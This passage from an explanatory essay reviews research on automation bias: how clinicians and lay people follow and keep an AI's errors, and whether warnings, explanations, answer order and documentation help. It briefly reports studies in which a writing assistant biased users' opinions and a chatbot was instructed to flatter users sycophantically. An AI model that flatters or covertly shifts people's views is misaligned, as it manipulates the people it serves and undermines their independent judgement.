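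The spacecraft simulation suggests that people lose practice mainly in the parts of a task that a machine does for them. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, one version of the aid diagnosed the fault and dealt with the fault automatically once the operator had confirmed the diagnosis. People who used this version did not improve at controlling the system by hand, while people who carried out the steps themselves did. Both groups became better at diagnosing faults, perhaps because they kept checking the aid's diagnoses. Training without the tool could therefore concentrate on the parts of the task that the tool normally does for the expert.

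Occasional work without the tool may not be enough. The Polish doctors each performed an average of 34 colonoscopies without AI in the three months after its introduction, and their detection rate still fell. If they had developed a habit of waiting for the box, they could have repeated it in all 34, because a doctor who misses a polyp usually doesn't find out. In practice on recordings, an instructor who knew where the polyps were could point out each one the doctor missed.

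## Warnings, documentation and the order of work

Practising on cases where a tool fails takes time, so an organisation may prefer quicker measures, such as an on-screen warning, a document about the tool's limits, or a rule that experts give their own answer first. These measures have to prevent errors that can persist after people stop using the tool. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) found that people helped by a biased AI kept making its mistakes after the researchers had removed it.

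### Mistakes that outlast the tool

The participants looked at pictures of made-up tissue samples, each a grid of dark and light cells, and decided whether each patient had a fictitious disease. For some participants, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and for the others, it was positive if most were light. An assisted group saw a label above each sample, "positive" or "negative", which they believed came from an AI. The label was always wrong for samples with 40 per cent dark cells and always right for the rest. An unassisted group saw the same samples without labels.

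Everyone then classified more samples without labels. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, repeated the experiment with first- and third-year medical students. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Participants | Assisted group, with labels (%) | Assisted group, after labels (%) | Unassisted group, same two stages (%) |
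|---|---|---|---|
| 199 people recruited online | 35 | 18 | 6, then 5 |
| 86 medical students | 35 | 26 | 1, then 1 |

The assisted groups also tended to classify evenly split samples, which had no right answer, in the direction of the AI's mistake. In another of the 2023 experiments, errors fell only from 37 to 33 per cent when the labels disappeared, although about 81 per cent of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

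The design resembles the water-jar task. The labelled samples correspond to the practice problems and the unlabelled ones to the test, and an unassisted group shows how easy the test is. The samples that the AI got wrong are like extinction problems, because the answer learned in practice fails and a simple rule works. However, Luchins' participants could check that their method gave the right amount of water, while nobody told the participants in this study whether their answers were correct. Some may have concluded that the AI was using information about the disease that the rule left out. They would then have learned a false belief from a source they trusted, which is different from overlooking a better solution.

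The study meets the second and third conditions for the Einstellung effect, since everyone had learned the correct rule and the unassisted groups rarely made mistakes. The AI's answer may also have come to mind first, but the researchers did not record where people looked. They suggest that participants either learned a new rule from the AI or were slow to start examining the samples carefully again. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by asking people to name the more common colour before giving a diagnosis. Those who had learned a new rule would name the right colour but still give the wrong diagnosis.

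None of the participants in the 2023 study were experts. Joseph Kvedar, a dermatologist at Harvard Medical School, praised its design as a psychology study but told Scientific American, in *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, that it has very limited implications for doctors and the tools they use. The participation of medical students only partly answers his objection, because the task required no medical knowledge. A pathologist who has examined real tissue for ten years has a much stronger habit of her own to weigh against the machine's output.

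### Three tests of a warning

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) used the same task to test whether a warning could prevent these mistakes. In each of three experiments, assisted participants classified 60 samples with the AI's labels and then 25 without them. The AI mislabelled 10 of the 60 samples, all of one type.

In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80 per cent were correct, and the rest read neither figure. In the other two experiments, people recruited online read either a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes or just a sentence saying that it can help reduce human error. The third experiment also had a group that read the warning but never used the AI.

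| Experiment | Information about the AI | Errors with labels (%) | Errors after labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29 | 19 |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20 | 13 |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | No warning | 30 | 28 |
| 2 | General warning | 17 | 14 |
| 3 | No warning | 35 | 24 |
| 3 | General warning | 32 | 15 |
| 3 | General warning, never used the AI | 4 | 6 |

These percentages again cover only the type of sample that the AI got wrong. Those for the second experiment average two groups of equal or nearly equal size, one whose AI raised false alarms and one whose AI missed the disease.

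In the first experiment, the information people received accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in their errors (partial eta squared 0.043). Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the error rate works better than stating the accuracy, but their direct comparison found no reliable difference between the two wordings (*p* = 0.997). The only reliable difference was between people told "20% wrong" and people given no figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the assisted stage.

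People who received no figure later estimated that the AI had been wrong 22 per cent of the time, close to the true 17 per cent, but they still made the most errors. Knowing roughly how often a tool fails is of limited use to someone who doesn't know which cases it fails on.

The general warning had a similar effect in the second experiment (partial eta squared 0.039) and roughly halved errors after the labels disappeared. In the third experiment, it made almost no difference while people were using the AI. Both assisted groups made far more errors than the people who worked alone, and this gap probably accounts for most of the larger effect of group (partial eta squared 0.145).

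After the labels disappeared, the unwarned group still did reliably worse than the people who had never used the AI, while the warned group did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning kept people from absorbing the AI's mistake. The evidence is weaker than this comparison suggests, because the warned and unwarned groups did not reliably differ.

The experiments also cannot show what harm a warning can do. Almost everyone could classify the other samples without help, so distrusting every label did them no harm. On a harder task, the same distrust could make people reject good advice. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 study by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

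### When warnings have no effect

Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, argues that knowing about an AI's influence gives little protection against it. One of his examples is a 1997 experiment by B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass, in which a computer praised people for their play in a guessing game. Some players knew that the praise had nothing to do with their performance, but they still felt better about themselves and thought more highly of the computer's competence than players who received neutral feedback.

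His main recent example is *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, which appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too*, 2,582 people took part. They wrote about issues such as the death penalty, some with an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. The assistant's users moved towards the side it favoured, and moved further than people who read similar suggestions as ordinary text. Neither warning people beforehand nor telling them about the bias afterwards reduced the shift, as Naaman, one of the researchers, confirmed to Scientific American.

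*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result. People discussed a personal issue with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Warning labels changed what people thought of the AI but not how much it influenced them.

The results probably differ from those of the tissue experiments partly because the tasks differ. A person who takes the warning seriously can check a tissue sample's label by looking at the cells, but an essay on the death penalty has no correct answer to check against, and each suggestion may be a reasonable argument. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people writing with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant showed them. A writer who sees three arguments about deterrence may reject two of them and never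 think about wrongful convictions.

This resembles the Einstellung effect more closely than accepting a wrong label does, because the suggestions may keep other ideas from coming to mind. But an opinion has no agreed better answer, so the second condition cannot be applied.

Differences between the tasks cannot fully explain the results, because the same general warning reduced errors with the AI in one tissue experiment but barely reduced them in the next. Chance differences between the groups may be part of the reason.

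Expert work includes both kinds of task. A doctor who has read a warning can look up a dose that a language model suggests, but the warning will not help her think of a disease that neither she nor the model has mentioned. Researchers could test this by giving warned and unwarned doctors two types of wrong advice, one that they could check against a reference and one that they could correct only by thinking of another diagnosis. If the nature of the task matters, the warning should help mainly with the first type.

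Requarth also describes a study in which people used ChatGPT to answer questions from a law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately. He acknowledges that nobody has yet followed scientists using AI in their own field to look for changes they didn't notice, so his claim about expertise goes further than the evidence.

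### Explanations and forced pauses

A tool can explain each answer instead of giving a general warning. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). Hospital clinicians diagnosed the cause of patients' breathing failure from written cases with chest X-rays, and were right 73 per cent of the time without AI. The researchers then showed them predictions from an ordinary AI model or a deliberately biased one, sometimes with an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

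| | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations sometimes highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which could have shown clinicians that the model was biased. Yet with explanations, clinicians regained only about 2 of the 11 points they had lost, and even this difference could be due to chance.

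Other studies also give little reason to rely on explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and, as Vicente and Matute note, found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8 per cent of the time if the AI highlighted the relevant part of the image and 85.3 per cent if it showed comparable images from past exams. When the advice was wrong, they were right 23.6 and 26.1 per cent of the time, respectively. Highlighting therefore improved accuracy only when the advice was correct.

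One possible reason, suggested by the Einstellung effect, is that an explanation of the machine's answer directs attention to evidence for that answer. Someone who needs to find a different diagnosis might do better with a list of the findings that the machine's answer doesn't explain, but these studies did not test that.

Forced pauses make people think before they can accept the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues asked people to look at pictures of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each, and replace it with something similar. One version of the program made them wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion. Another showed the suggestion only if they asked for it, and a third made them answer before seeing it.

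Taken together, these three versions led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than versions that showed the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people still followed some wrong suggestions, and they tended to dislike the versions that protected them best. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. The main comparison combined the three versions, so it doesn't show how much a pause achieves by itself.

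A pause is probably more useful before the machine's answer appears than after it. During the 30-second pause, people could look at the meal and form their own view. But a doctor who has to wait before confirming a machine's diagnosis could spend the time going back over it, as the chess players did with the smothered mate.

### Who answers first

In many public bodies, a machine gives its assessment and an official confirms or changes it, so the official may never have to form an independent judgement. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, describe RisCanvi, a system that prison officials in Catalonia use to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Officials disagree with it 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the inmates it classifies as high risk go on to reoffend. The other 82 per cent were not necessarily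 misclassified, because an 18 per cent risk may be high compared with that of other inmates. But the low rate of disagreement makes it unclear how much the officials add.

Agudo and colleagues tested the order of work with 150 members of the public in Spain. Each person read witness statements about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Half gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and half saw the AI's first. The AI was right about the first two defendants but contradicted the witness statements about the third.

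| | Own judgement first (%) | AI first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: own judgement correct | 66.2 | 36.8 |
| AI wrong: correct when confirming or changing the AI's verdict | 43.2 | 34.2 |
| AI right: own judgement correct in both cases | 35.1 | 63.2 |

People who judged the third case before seeing the AI's mistaken verdict did much better, but they lost most of this advantage once they saw it. The remaining gap, between 43.2 and 34.2 per cent, could be due to chance. A blocked search cannot explain the drop, because these people had already given the correct answer.

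Most people who answered wrongly did not adopt the AI's answer. Of the 74 people who judged first, 32 ended with the correct answer, ten with the AI's answer and 32 with "medium". Moving to the middle suggests compromise or doubt more than complete trust in the AI. The last row of the table also shows that people benefited from seeing the AI's answer first when it was right.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) also had people answer before they saw a biased AI's responses. When the AI disagreed, people changed their answer about a third of the time. Over many rounds, their first answers became more biased too. Recording an answer first may therefore protect the judgement in the current case while the AI's influence builds up over later ones.

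Doing the whole task alone first did not help either. In Vicente and Matute's 2023 study, one group classified 40 samples without the AI and misclassified 7 per cent of the difficult type. Once the AI's labels appeared, the group misclassified 37 per cent, the same as people who had used the AI from the start.

In experiments with experts, neither order has been consistently better. The veterinary radiologists in Fogliato's experiment followed the AI less when they answered first, whether its findings were correct or mistaken. In Pesapane's experiment, breast radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often in either order. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians' scores were similar in either order.

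### What the order gains and costs

Having the expert answer first should reduce the tool's influence, which helps only when the tool is wrong. An invented example shows how the gains and losses can balance. Suppose an expert working alone is right in 70 of 100 cases. When the tool answers first, the expert accepts 60 per cent of its wrong answers in cases the expert would have got right, and 80 per cent of its right answers in cases the expert would have got wrong. When the expert answers first, both figures fall by 40 points, to 20 and 40 per cent. For simplicity, assume that answers on which the two agree never change.

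| Number of cases out of 100 | More accurate tool | Less accurate tool |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 45 |
| Only the expert right | 15 | 25 |
| Only the tool right | 25 | 15 |
| Neither right | 5 | 15 |
| Final answer right, tool first | 81 | 67 |
| Final answer right, expert first | 77 | 71 |

With the more accurate tool, an expert who answers first avoids six wrong answers but misses ten right ones. With the less accurate tool, the expert avoids ten wrong answers and misses six right ones. So if the order changes both acceptance rates by the same amount, the expert should answer first only when the expert is more accurate than the tool. An order that helped people reject wrong answers without also rejecting right ones would be better with either tool.

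The cost of different mistakes matters as well. A hospital might accept ten more missed suggestions to avoid six needless operations.

Answering first may also strengthen the expert's own mental set. Suppose a doctor writes "gout" before consulting a language model about a swollen knee. She now has a recorded decision to defend, and may read the model's suggestion of infection only to find fault with it. But she would have thought of gout even if she had written nothing. Fogliato's experiment cannot show whether recording an answer makes an expert more committed to it, because the group that recorded no answer also saw the AI's output from the start. A third group could test this by studying each case without the AI for the same length of time but recording nothing.

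As a compromise, an expert could record observations and several possible answers before seeing the tool's output. The doctor would write "hot knee, sudden onset, no fluid test yet" and list both gout and infection. She would still have an independent record to compare with the tool's answer, but no single conclusion to defend. The tool could then list the findings that each diagnosis leaves unexplained. *From Tool to Teammate* used a similar comparison of answers, but the trial did not test whether recording observations works better than recording a diagnosis.

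### What useful documentation would contain

In 2019 Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it performs in different conditions and for different groups of people. Such documentation could help experts more than a general warning if it showed them which answers to doubt.

The AI in the tissue experiments was wrong on 10 of 60 samples, or about 17 per cent. A person who knows only this figure has to doubt every label a little. But the AI was wrong on every sample with 40 per cent dark cells and right on all the others, so a warning to ignore its label on those samples would be enough for users to know when to rely on it. Real tools rarely fail in such a clear pattern, but a radiology program might still miss many more cancers in dense breasts than in others.

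Four items seem worth including, though researchers have tested them to very different degrees.

| Item | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| Known failures by type of case | Mozannar and colleagues taught people such rules before they started work, and accuracy could improve. The tasks did not involve experts. |
| Error rates | Vicente and Matute found fewer errors with "20% wrong" than with no figure, but only among students and for part of the task. |
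| A worked example of a failure | Bahner, Manzey and colleagues let trainees experience failures, which made them check more. They did not test a written example. |
| Recorded reasons for accepting or overriding | None of these experiments tested this as a remedy. |

The document should give separate error rates for misses and false alarms, because a single figure can hide a serious weakness. If 10 of 1,000 patients have cancer, a program that calls everyone healthy is right 99 per cent of the time but misses every cancer. The document should also give the tool's version and the test date, since an update may remove an old failure or introduce a new one.

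A worked example of a failure should show experts how to notice the mistake. For an X-ray program, it could include an image with a missed nodule, the program's output, the findings that should have raised doubts and the final diagnosis. Experts would see why the wrong answer looked convincing, which they can't learn from a percentage. But they may learn to look only for that type of failure, as Bahner's trainees did, so several different examples would probably be better than one.

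Having experts record their reasons when they accept or reject a tool's answers would help an organisation understand those decisions. If 40 doctors note that they overrode the same alert because the patient's "allergy" was an upset stomach, the hospital can correct the alert. The notes would also help researchers distinguish a mental set from distrust, although people may not know their own reasons.

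Organisations should ask people for reasons when they agree with a tool as well as when they disagree. Vicente and Matute point out that people may follow an AI against their own judgement to avoid being blamed if they contradict it and are wrong. A form that requires a reason only for disagreement makes this worse, because agreeing is then safer and quicker. Giving reasons can also become routine, as it may have for clinicians who override drug alerts. Organisations could keep the work manageable by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases.

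### What EU law requires

Parts of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 are relevant to these measures: Article 4 covers AI literacy, and Articles 13 and 14 cover documentation and human oversight of high-risk systems. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

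| Article | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | In the 2024 wording, organisations that supply or use AI must take measures to give their staff sufficient knowledge of it | 2 February 2025 |
| 13 | Suppliers of high-risk systems must provide instructions that let users interpret the output and use it properly | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

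Articles 13 and 14 apply from the earlier date to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring or assessing the risk that someone will reoffend, and from the later date to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including many medical devices.

The European Commission's original Omnibus proposal would have replaced the duty in Article 4 with a duty on the Commission and national governments to encourage AI literacy. Organisations should therefore check the amended wording before relying on the 2024 version.

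Article 13 covers some of the documentation that experts need. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and known circumstances in which using it could create risks. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well it performs for particular groups of people. This is close to listing failures by type of case, but a supplier could report performance by age and sex and leave out the type of image the program most often gets wrong. The article does not require a worked example of a failure.

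Article 14 of the Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, decide to disregard that output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names. The experiments suggest that awareness is often not enough. In the third tissue experiment, people who had read that AI makes mistakes accepted almost as many wrong labels as people who had not.

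The Act also does not specify the order of work. A hospital could show doctors the machine's diagnosis first, with one button to confirm it and another to change it, and still argue that the doctors were free to disregard it. Vicente and Matute object that current legislation does not define adequate supervision. One practical way to measure it would be to insert known errors into a sample of test cases, then count how many the overseers catch and how many correct answers they reject.
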